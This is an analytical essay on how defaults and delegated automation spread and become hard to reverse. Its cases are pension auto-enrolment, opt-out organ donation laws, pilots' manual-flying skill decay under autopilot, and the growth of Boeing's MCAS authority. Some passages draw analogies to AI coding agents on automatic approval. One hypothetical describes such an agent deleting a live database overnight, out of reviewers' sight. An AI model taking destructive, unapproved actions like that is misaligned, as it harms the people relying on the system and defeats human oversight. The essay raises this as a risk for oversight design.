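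Suppose 12 employees in every 100 opt out, and at each re-enrolment a quarter of those still outside don't opt out again. After nine years only five would be outside, even if none of the other seven had ever decided to save. This ratchet is deliberate, and there is a reasonable case for it. Someone who opted out at 25 to pay off a debt may have forgotten by 28, and the employer's contribution makes staying in worthwhile for most people. But the case depends on saving being the better choice. If the same procedure were applied to AI, automatic approval would regularly be switched back on for teams that had rejected it, and the other teams would never be asked whether they still wanted it.

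Britain also raised the minimum contribution from 2% of pay to 5% and then to 8%, and Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs didn't rise significantly. But American savers refused their increases in large numbers. One likely reason is that Americans could refuse the increase and stay in the plan, whereas British employees on the minimum had to accept the higher rate or leave. Leaving also meant losing a larger employer contribution, since the employer's minimum rose from 1% to 3%. When people can refuse a step only by giving up what they already have, a low refusal rate is weak evidence that they wanted it.

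Participation in workplace pensions is now high, and *Workplace pension participation and savings trends* (2026), from the British government's Department for Work and Pensions, describes it as stable after years of growth. According to Pensions Age's *AE-eligible workplace pension participation reaches 90%; opt-out rates edge higher*, 22.6 million eligible employees were saving in 2025 (AE stands for automatic enrolment). Between 11% and 12% of new savers opted out, slightly more than before. That is close to the older estimates of 7% to 12% in the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who leaves their pension after being automatically enrolled*, although the studies measure leaving in different ways.

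The default has also gradually covered more people without any change to its wording. It applies to employees who earn more than £10,000 a year, and that threshold has stayed the same while wages have risen. At firms with fewer than five staff, however, only about 55% of eligible private-sector employees were saving. The figures don't show whether the rest opted out or their employers never enrolled them.

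By 2023, about 40% of US private-sector workers in savings plans were in one with automatic enrolment, and 40% of the plans that Vanguard administered raised contributions automatically. Congress has made both features compulsory in most plans set up after 29 December 2022, starting with plan years that begin in 2025. Employees can still opt out, but most employers who start a plan no longer choose the default.

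### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Savers choose their own contribution rates, bear the cost of staying at 3%, and see the deduction on every payslip. They do revisit their choices. At the firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since the early months. The person who could turn off an AI agent's automatic approval, by contrast, is often not the one whom a mistake would hurt, and gets no regular reminder of the risk comparable to a payslip. Defaults for AI systems may therefore attract less attention than pension defaults.

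Employers and governments chose to enrol people because they believed that most of them saved too little, so when people stay with the default, that is largely what its designers wanted. This was less true of the terms on which people were enrolled. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, the default contribution rate of 3% was half of what an employee needed to contribute to get the full employer match after a year, and well below what most people chose for themselves. A company that sells an AI agent is a less neutral adviser than an employer or government, because it sets the default for its customers and has a commercial interest in how much they use the product. Its customers may still treat the default as advice.

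The biggest difference between pension enrolment and AI autonomy is how hard each is to reverse. A saver can stop contributions with a phone call or a form, and going back to a full salary takes no special skill, even after twenty years. A team that has stopped reviewing an AI system's commands may no longer be able to review them properly.

American workers' pension arrangements also ended when they changed jobs, whether or not anyone had thought about it. An AI agent's settings usually stay with the project when its staff leave, so the new team inherits a grant of autonomy that none of its members made. An organisation could create a similar break by turning approvals back on whenever a new team takes over a project and requiring that team to choose whether to keep them, as the financial company's form once required a choice.

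## Organ donation: what opt-out laws change and what they do not

Opt-out laws have greatly changed organ donor registers but have had much less effect on the number of donors. In many countries, a nurse or doctor still speaks to the family before surgeons remove any organs. Pension enrolment by default has no similar step. Once an employer has enrolled someone, the payroll system takes the money and nobody asks again.

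### What 98% consent means

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein proposed that countries could save lives by treating everyone as a donor unless they object. They first asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors by default, another read that they were, and a third had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one click. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default. Most people were apparently willing to donate when asked, and the opt-in default reduced how many agreed. But the choice was hypothetical and didn't involve anyone's family.

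Their other evidence, a comparison of 11 European countries, became more famous. Average consent was about 15% in the four opt-in countries and 98% in the seven opt-out ones, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024). The opt-in figures, such as Denmark's 4%, count people who had signed up, while the opt-out figures, such as Austria's 99.98%, count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never heard of the register. If nobody in either country had ever filled in a form, the gap would have been 100 points. The comparison shows that few people register a choice, but it can't show how many want to donate.

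Johnson and Goldstein also looked at actual donations in 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001. After adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. The estimated donor rate was thus 16% higher under opt-out, a much smaller difference than the sixfold gap in recorded consent.

### From a death to a transplant

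Fewer than 1% of people in the UK die in circumstances that allow donation, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Donors usually die in intensive care, where doctors either confirm death with neurological tests (donation after brain death) or withdraw treatment and expect the heart to stop soon afterwards (donation after circulatory death). Staff have to recognise a possible donor and refer the patient to a specialist nurse, who checks the donor register and talks to the family. If the family agrees, a surgical team still has to arrive in time and find the organs usable.

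In the year to March 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant audited 35,467 deaths in British intensive care units and emergency departments. Staff held 2,911 conversations with families about donation, and about 1,710 ended in consent. In the same year 1,403 people became donors after death. A few of them may not have been in the audit, which excludes hospital wards and patients over 80. Families can also withdraw consent, and NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that more did so than usual in April because of delays in retrieving the organs.

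An opt-out law directly affects only one of these steps, the conversation with the family. It can't produce a donor if the hospital never refers the patient.

### What relatives learn from silence

Some laws let doctors follow the dead person's recorded decision without asking relatives. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum call this strict consent in *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019). Under soft consent, staff ask the family, whose answer usually prevails. All four nations of the UK have soft opt-out systems. The table shows how often British families agreed to donation in the year to March 2025, using figures from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025).

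| What the dead person had decided | Conversations | Family agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Had said yes | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| No decision, and the law presumed consent | 1,003 | 48.2% |
| No decision, and the law did not presume consent | 300 | 37.7% |
| Had said no | 316 | 0% |

Newer figures from NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) are similar. In the year to March 2026, families refused in 602 of the 1,092 cases where the law presumed consent, and 167 families overruled a relative who had said yes.

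People who register may come from families that already favour donation, so the first two rows don't prove that registering persuades families. Comparing the middle two rows suggests that presuming consent adds roughly ten points. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the groups, because the law doesn't presume consent for children or recent arrivals. Since presumed consent applied in only about a third of conversations, a ten-point effect would raise the overall rate by less than four points.

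England's opt-out law changed the legal meaning of silence, but families still have good reason to give silence little weight. In England, 40% of people have registered a yes, 4% a no, and 56% nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the population would like to donate and nobody registers against their wishes. Of every 100 people, the 56 silent ones then include 30 who wanted to donate and 26 who did not, so a relative who knows nothing else can infer a 54% chance that a silent person wanted to donate. If the four people who opted out had stayed silent too, that chance would be 50%, so the law has hardly changed what relatives can infer from silence.

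When a country records only objections, keen donors look the same on the register as people who never thought about donation. Steffel and colleagues suggest that relatives may hesitate more under presumed consent because they can't tell whether the person wanted to donate or just never opted out.

Many families in England also saw themselves as the main decision-makers and didn't regard presumed consent as a choice the dead person had made, according to a government-commissioned evaluation. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation.

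### Comparing countries and comparing years

Most of the older research favours opt-out. Steffel and colleagues list 21 studies that found higher consent, donation or transplantation under opt-out and one that found a decrease. Many of these studies are weak. One reported that donations at an Austrian centre rose by 119% after the law changed in 1982, but its baseline went back to 1965, when transplantation was still new. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) is stronger. It followed 48 countries for 13 years and adjusted for wealth, hospital beds, religion and other factors. According to Steffel and colleagues, it found 43% more deceased donors under opt-out.

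Arshad and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems*, compared 2016 data from 35 mostly rich countries. The opt-out countries had 20.3 deceased donors per million people, and the opt-in countries had 15.4. This difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the law has no effect, because the gap was nearly a third and the sample was only 35 very different countries. Opt-out countries had far fewer living donors, 4.8 per million against 15.7, and total transplant rates were almost the same.

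Countries that choose opt-out may differ from others in ways no study can fully adjust for, so following countries that switched is more informative. Dallacker and colleagues did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only five of 39 opt-out countries where practice really changed and there was enough data from before and after the change. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year with or without the new law. The switch itself was associated with a 1.7% decrease in the odds, with a plausible range from a 6.6% decrease to a 3.5% increase. Donations didn't grow faster afterwards either, which counts against the idea that opt-out laws just need time to work.

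That analysis compares each country with its own earlier trend. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) instead compares six countries that switched to opt-out with 18 that kept opt-in. It estimates that switching added an average of 1.21 deceased donors per million people, or 7%, with an interval from about 4% fewer to 18% more. Johnson and Goldstein's estimate of 16% falls just inside that interval but well outside Dallacker's. The results also varied widely by country. Deceased donors rose by about five per million in Argentina and Wales and fell by about three per million in England.

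Güntürkün and colleagues found a clearer effect on living donors, whose numbers fell by 29% relative to the countries that kept opt-in. Opt-out laws mostly changed the donor register, but the surveys and experiments suggest that people think such a law has already solved the shortage, so they feel less need to give a kidney themselves. The size of the fall is uncertain because three of the six countries switched during the pandemic, when hospitals were postponing operations.

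### Wales after 2015, England after 2020

Wales introduced opt-out on 1 December 2015, and at first it seemed to work. In November 2018 the Welsh Government (2018) announced a consent rate of 80.5%, compared with 66.2% in England. England followed in May 2020, when the government promised 700 additional transplants a year, according to a ministerial statement on the *Report of the Organ Utilisation Group* (O'Brien, 2023). The table shows what share of families agreed to donation after that.

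| Year to March | England | Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68.6% | 69.1% | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| 2023 | 60.7% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| 2025 | 58.6% | 57.2% | 63.1% | 59.0% |

In the year to March 2026, the consent rate for the whole UK fell further, to 57%. Wales has lost its lead, but it holds only about 130 of these conversations a year, so chance alone can move its rate by several points. Leah McLaughlin, who studies the Welsh system at Bangor University, says consent there is no better than when the law began.

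The new laws probably didn't cause the decline. Northern Ireland's rate dropped by 14 points between the first two rows of the table, but its opt-out law only took effect in June 2023. Jansen and colleagues point to falling public satisfaction with the health service, which correlated with consent (0.73), but two things that worsen over the same few years will correlate even if neither causes the other.

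The number of donors can rise while consent falls. Wales had 54 deceased donors in the year to March 2022 and 75 in the year to March 2026, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026). Donors after brain death numbered 38 in both years, so the whole increase came from donation after circulatory death. That looks more like a change in hospital practice than in families' decisions. The Welsh health secretary, Miles (2025), credits the law with 198 additional donors in ten years, but this counts everyone whose consent the law presumed, including some whose families would have agreed under the old system.

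The Netherlands went further than Britain and recorded a status for every adult. Those who ignored the letters went down as having "no objection", and families still refuse in more than half of these cases. The rate at which Dutch families agreed rose from 48% in 2020 to 60% in 2021, which sounds like success. But 31% of residents had registered a no, and staff stopped approaching many of their families, so refusals moved from the bedside to the register. Among all potential donors, consent went from 33.8% before the law to 35.8% afterwards, a difference that chance could explain. (Jansen and colleagues' table has the two Dutch rows the wrong way round, as their yearly counts show.)

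A British working group of officials and transplant specialists has since recommended keeping the opt-out law, but it advises staff not to raise the law with grieving families because citing it may provoke resistance.

### Spain's other explanation

People who favour opt-out often cite Spain, which had 46.7 deceased donors per million people in 2022, compared with about 21 in the UK. Spain passed a presumed consent law in 1979, though doctors there still ask the family. Ten years later, it had only about 14 donors per million. The rise came after 1989, when Rafael Matesanz set up a national transplant organisation that put trained coordinators, mostly intensive care doctors, into hospitals to find possible donors and talk to relatives.

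Matesanz has long said that this organisation made the difference. In *Opt-out legislations* (2019), he and his successor, Beatriz Domínguez-Gil, wrote that there was no clear example of a country with a sustained increase in donation after changing its law. They have an interest in crediting their own organisation, but the dates support their claim.

The World Economic Forum (2018) reported that 13% of Spanish families refused donation, compared with 37% in England. If England's consent rate had risen from 63% to Spain's 87% and nothing else had changed, England would have had 38% more donors. But Spain had more than twice as many donors per person as the UK, so much of its advantage must have come from differences that arose before anyone spoke to a family, in the number of possible donors and how many of them hospitals found.

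### The second decision

A default settles the outcome when nobody decides again later. Where somebody does, its effect is roughly

share who stay silent × (chance of a yes under the new default − chance under the old one)

For a pension, the bracketed term is close to 1, because changing the default moves an employee who does nothing from certainly not saving to certainly saving. For organ donation in Britain, it may be about 0.1. The old opt-in default didn't decide whether someone became a donor either, since families of unregistered people could already agree to donation.

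An automated system can have a comparable second decision. Suppose a coding agent works overnight without approval, but a colleague who didn't choose its settings must review each change, and can refuse it, before it reaches customers. Switching the agent to automatic approval then changes what happens in its workspace, but perhaps little of what reaches customers. The review covers only actions that wait for the colleague, so it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a live database during the night.

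The second decision is not a real safeguard if the reviewer can't judge the change, accepts changes out of habit, or assumes that somebody has already checked because the agent was allowed to act. Bereaved families are better placed to decide than most reviewers. They face the question perhaps once in their lives, they knew the person, and a trained nurse sits with them. They also lose nothing by refusing, whereas a reviewer who refuses may delay a release.

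This protection also prevents some transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant estimates that about 2,300 more would have taken place if families had not refused last year. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because not every consent leads to a donor, but some of the people whose families refused would certainly have wanted to donate. This creates steady pressure to limit the family's role. Researchers at Bangor want the law to give more weight to decisions people register while alive, and some of the countries that Güntürkün and colleagues studied later abolished the family veto.

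If relatives lose that veto, presumed consent becomes final, even though the default hasn't changed. The same could happen to the coding team if it accepts automatic approval because a colleague reads every change, then a year later gives that job to another AI model. The agent's original setting would then have far more effect than it did when the team agreed to it.

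## Airline autopilots: how manual flying became the exception

The option to take back control from an automated system protects people only if whoever takes over can still do the job. Airline pilots monitor the autopilot and can switch it off and fly the aircraft themselves. But the autopilot now flies all but a few minutes of a typical flight, so pilots get little practice at the flying they might have to take over. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It set no minimum amount of manual flying, and three years later it had not checked whether anything had changed.

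### Modes that change without a command

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold or reach a chosen heading and altitude. An autothrottle sets the engine power, usually to keep a chosen speed. A flight management computer stores the route and can direct both from just after take-off until landing. The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer but does not move the controls. Pilots can combine these systems in many ways, so "flying by hand" may mean following the flight director's cues while the autothrottle controls the speed, or doing everything manually from the basic instruments, which pilots call flying on raw data.

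Each system works in modes, which determine its goal. Pilots select many modes, but the system changes some automatically in response to the state of the aircraft. For example, an autopilot that is following a calculated path may switch to holding a speed if the aircraft can't stay on the path. A small label on the display changes, and the pilots have to notice it. Airlines said automatic mode changes were common when interviewed for the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a study by a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers.

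A mode change of this kind contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot wanted to descend faster and selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft slowed far below its target speed and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died.

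According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators blamed the crew for mishandling the descent, monitoring the speed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. They found that the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately, contributed to the crash. The pilot was steering by hand at the time, but he had left the speed to a system that was no longer controlling it. Switching off the autopilot more often would not by itself prevent this kind of accident, because the confusion arose from using one automatic system without the other.

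### Why airlines preferred the autopilot

Airlines had good reasons to favour automation, which flies more precisely than people do, saves fuel and leaves pilots time for other tasks. Fatal accidents have also become rarer with each generation of airliner. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), from RASG-PA, the aviation safety group for the Americas, attributes this trend partly to cockpit technology.

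Air traffic control then came to depend on that precision. To fit in more traffic, regulators cut the minimum vertical distance between aircraft above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines use the autopilot to keep to it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) counted more than 1,550 American flight procedures that rely on automated navigation. Between 2010 and 2013, seven of the ten busiest American airports greatly increased their use of such procedures for arrivals. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot with one button, but practicing manual flying is feasible or permitted in fewer parts of a flight.

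Some airlines' policies further limited pilots' opportunities to fly by hand. The inspector general's auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found that two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

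FAA officials estimated that pilots use automation 90% of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry, and only two of the nine airlines had analysed their own pilots' autopilot use. Recorded flight data suggest that the estimate is, if anything, too low. Cranfield University's *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?* examined a year of data from a fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights averaging just under 72 minutes. On 95% of them, the autopilot was off for less than 7 minutes and 20 seconds, about a tenth of an average flight. RASG-PA reports that manual flying averaged under five minutes at three large airlines.

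Pilots who fly by hand for the same number of minutes per flight can get very different amounts of practice in a year, depending on how long their flights are. Suppose a pilot spends 600 hours a year in the air, and each flight includes five minutes of manual flying, split equally between two pilots. On 72-minute flights, the pilot makes 500 trips and gets about 21 hours of practice a year. On ten-hour flights, the pilot makes 60 trips and gets two and a half hours, or less if the crew includes extra pilots.

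### What the accident records can show

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, and 734 first-hand reports from American pilots and controllers. It also used observers' records of 9,155 normal flights and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

Over 60% of the accident reports identified an error in manual handling, such as a wrong control input or a failure to take over properly after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots made errors in selecting modes in seven accidents (27%). More than half of the reports described pilots who were too detached from the flying to take control when they needed to, and about a quarter described pilots who were overconfident in the automation.

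These figures don't show that pilots had become worse at flying. The group chose accidents that involved managing an aircraft's path and speed, and it warns that its percentages don't apply to accidents in general. It also had no comparable set of accidents from before automation. Pilots usually land by hand, so errors in manual handling would be common in landing accidents even if skills had never declined. Almost every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skills, but few could provide direct evidence because they didn't normally measure those skills.

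The observations of normal flights are more useful for understanding mode confusion. Problems with modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings that observers gave crews for their use of automation during climb and descent. Calling out each mode change, as some airlines require, didn't fully protect crews. Those who avoided trouble had worked out beforehand what the aircraft would do after each selection. Predicting this takes a working knowledge of the automation as well as practice in flying without it.

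### Sixteen pilots without the computer

Skill decay is the loss of a person's ability to do a task because a system now does it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots for skill decay in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. A working 747 pilot played the co-pilot, carrying out routine tasks on request but giving no advice.

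In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. Only two said they practised with the automatic systems off, but most kept reasonable control. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying on raw data, compared with 2% on autopilot. The researchers concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were somewhat rusty but mostly intact.

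Speed control during the abandoned landing was worst when pilots had the flight director and autothrottle on but the autopilot off. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than ten knots, compared with only two on raw data. This suggests that the pilots had trouble with the autothrottle when they steered by hand, much as the Asiana pilot did.

The pilots could fly the aircraft, but they navigated much less well, losing track of where it was and what came next. Without the flight management computer, they had to follow a paper chart and tune the aircraft's receiver to radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they remembered how to use the equipment, but only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and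 six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

Casner and colleagues also introduced faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but several didn't compare the faulty instrument with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the control column shook to warn of a stall (a loss of lift). Half the pilots set off that warning at least four times.

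About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% of the time without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that following the computer's work closely may preserve navigation skills. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8. Less attentive people may also simply be worse navigators.

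The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how well they navigated before they relied on computers. The argument that their skills decayed rests partly on research from 1971, in which pilots learned instrument flying, stopped for four months and then took a test. Like the pilots in the study, they kept their hand control better than their memory for procedures.

Other studies are less reassuring about hand control. In 2010 Michael Gillen tested 30 American airline pilots on basic instruments. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the pilots fell below the standard for an airline licence on every manoeuvre, although they believed their skills were still good. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach, also found that fine control had eroded. These results are compatible with Casner's, because Casner and colleagues counted only large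 deviations, and a pilot can become noticeably less precise without going 300 feet off altitude.

All 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues had practised hand-flying extensively when they first trained, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to pilots whose initial training includes less of it. If the findings don't apply to those pilots, manual flying could remain an adequate fallback for decades after airlines stopped maintaining the skill, then weaken as the extensively trained pilots retire.

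### Ten years of advice

The FAA issued its first alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, in January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. The alert warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged airlines to find opportunities for manual flying, for example when the workload was low, and to emphasise it in training. The alert was a recommendation, so airlines could ignore it.

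Three years later, the inspector general found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying as a result. The FAA had no method for measuring how often pilots flew by hand, and its inspectors had no guidance on judging whether pilots got enough practice. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. One pilot who conducted tests for the FAA said most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of a mistake during the test.

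The FAA repeated its advice on manual flying in 2017 and then planned a *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*. The voluntary questionnaire, which the research organisation MITRE was to distribute, covers whether airlines changed their policies and what data they used to judge the effect, but not how much time their pilots spend flying by hand.

In November 2022 the FAA replaced brief alerts with detailed guidance, *Flightpath Management*, which recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at times for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. It also advises airlines to avoid hand-flying quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This advice came from ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training. In *Recommendation 16-9* (2016), the committee said it knew of no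 evidence for a particular target and wanted to revisit the question if any appeared.

Later evidence shows little sign of a large change in practice. The average of under five minutes that RASG-PA reported dates from 2024, eleven years after the first alert, although it doesn't show what the same three airlines did before. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that 30% of the 23 airlines surveyed admitted knowing little about their pilots' manual proficiency. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued updated advice in June 2025 recommending that pilots assess the risks before flying by hand.

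The FAA achieved more where it used binding rules. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in manually flown departures and arrivals, slow flight, and recovery from stalls and other dangerous conditions. Pilots do these exercises in a simulator and often know what is coming. In Casner's study, pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others.

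### Advice without a number

The FAA's advice gave pilots permission to fly by hand but left the autopilot as the normal choice. A captain who flies manually immediately has more work, gives the other pilot more to monitor, and may make an error that the airline's data recorders pick up. The benefit may come years later, in an emergency that most pilots never face. The FAA also lists reasons for caution, including weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, fatigue and inexperience. Each is sensible, but together they can rule out most flights, as the airline with the "low-threat" rule showed.

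A quota would change this, but it could also do harm. A pilot short of hours near the end of the month might fly manually in poor weather. An hour spent holding a steady course would count as much as an hour spent on difficult arrivals, and steering by the flight director wouldn't exercise the navigation skills that were weakest in Casner's test. The size of the quota matters too. Ten hours a month, the FAA's example of a quota to avoid, would be 120 hours a year, almost six times the 21 hours in the short-haul calculation above.

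Regulators already set minimums for other kinds of practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and pilots who fly on instruments can't go more than six months without practice. A useful minimum for manual flying might specify tasks instead of hours, such as one arrival a month without the flight management computer. Pilots could do this in a simulator if traffic makes it unsafe in the air.

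The FAA's position is hard to change because it makes quotas for manual flying conditional on evidence that few airlines collect. Cranfield's analysis shows that ordinary flight data already record when the autopilot is off. Airlines could compare those records with pilots' performance in the simulator to find out how much practice makes a difference. Until someone does this, the lack of evidence will keep favouring the current arrangement, although nobody has shown that five minutes of manual flying per flight is enough.

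Airlines seem to have good reason to prefer automation for routine flying, and they would probably choose it again today. The ratchet is that manual flying has become a weaker fallback. Regulators responded to evidence of weak manual skills by issuing more advice, but it is unclear whether pilots flew more by hand as a result. Meanwhile, new flight procedures kept making the autopilot harder to do without.

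### Autoland for emergencies

Emergency autoland systems for small aircraft limit delegation to cases where the pilot may be unable to fly. With Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, a passenger can press a button to start the system if the pilot collapses. It can also start by itself if it detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

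Autoland's authority ends with the flight, and it doesn't reduce pilots' practice because it never does their routine flying. Ordinary autopilots do that flying, and they may hand control back to the pilots at the hardest moment, when a sensor fails or the aircraft leaves its normal limits.

Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started automatically because of the low pressure and broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They let Autoland continue because they faced mountains, icing and an unexplained fault, and it landed the plane safely near Denver.

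The system therefore activated on a sign that the pilots might be incapacitated, but they were not. The error seems reasonable, because people without oxygen can lose consciousness before they realise they are in danger. But the pilots' choice also widened the system's use, from replacing a pilot who can't fly to helping two who could. If pilots began to use it whenever a flight became difficult, they would lose practice at the flying that ordinary autopilots leave to them.

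### One pilot in the cruise

EASA set its limit before airlines began delegating a second pilot's work to automation. On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while another rests, which could allow airlines to carry smaller crews. EASA commissioned a study, which concluded in 2025 that a level of safety equal to that of two pilots at the controls could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits.

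The study raised concerns that a lone pilot could fall asleep or become ill, would have no colleague to catch errors, and might need help from a resting pilot who was still groggy after waking. Supporters can reply that cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight and that automation already does most of the work, but the quiet also makes it harder to stay alert, as the wandering thoughts of Casner's pilots suggest.

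EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot. The French senators who reviewed the camera trial did the opposite by treating inconclusive results as a reason to continue. EASA was able to be strict because airlines had not yet reduced their crews, retrained their staff or budgeted for the change. Its conclusion applies to current cockpits, so manufacturers can try again with better equipment. They can also point out that a second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, since three people in the Asiana cockpit missed the same mode change.

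## Boeing's MCAS: authority that grew between safety reviews

The single-pilot proposal was one large change, and EASA assessed all of it before any airline adopted it. Authority that grows in smaller steps is harder to assess. While developing the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, could move part of the tail, but didn't redo the safety assessment for the stronger version. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and Boeing and the FAA reduced its authority only after the second.

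### A function for flying by hand

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In one test manoeuvre, a tight, high-speed turn, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but certification rules require a smooth response. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these didn't solve the problem, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

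MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabiliser called elevators. To avoid holding the column for long, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser, usually with an electric switch. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators can't counteract it. When a sensor measured a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It did this without the pilot's approval, while the pilot was flying by hand, whereas autopilot modes change after the pilot has handed over the flying.

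### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

MCAS was first designed to act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Both figures appear in Boeing's internal specifications, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained. The Indonesian transport safety agency's final report on the first crash, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also gives 0.6 degrees as the original limit, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

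The new version had to work without a high G-force, because an aircraft can approach a stall in level flight, where the G-force is normal. That left the angle of attack as the trigger, and MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. When a Boeing engineer asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, a false reading would have mattered only during a hard manoeuvre. After the redesign, it could set off MCAS in ordinary flight.

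Boeing had already put a version of MCAS with more safeguards on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. Specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities later reviewed the MAX's certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it.

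### Each step against the one before

Boeing analysed possible failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks, failures or safety for any revision after C.

Boeing's reason was that high speed was the critical case, which has some basis in physics. The force on a tail surface grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a tilt of 2.5 degrees has about the same effect as a tilt of 0.6 degrees at twice the speed. A single movement by the new version was therefore not necessarily worse than one by the old. But this comparison leaves out how much more easily a faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS. It also leaves out that an aircraft speeds up when its nose is down, which makes the same tilt more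 powerful.

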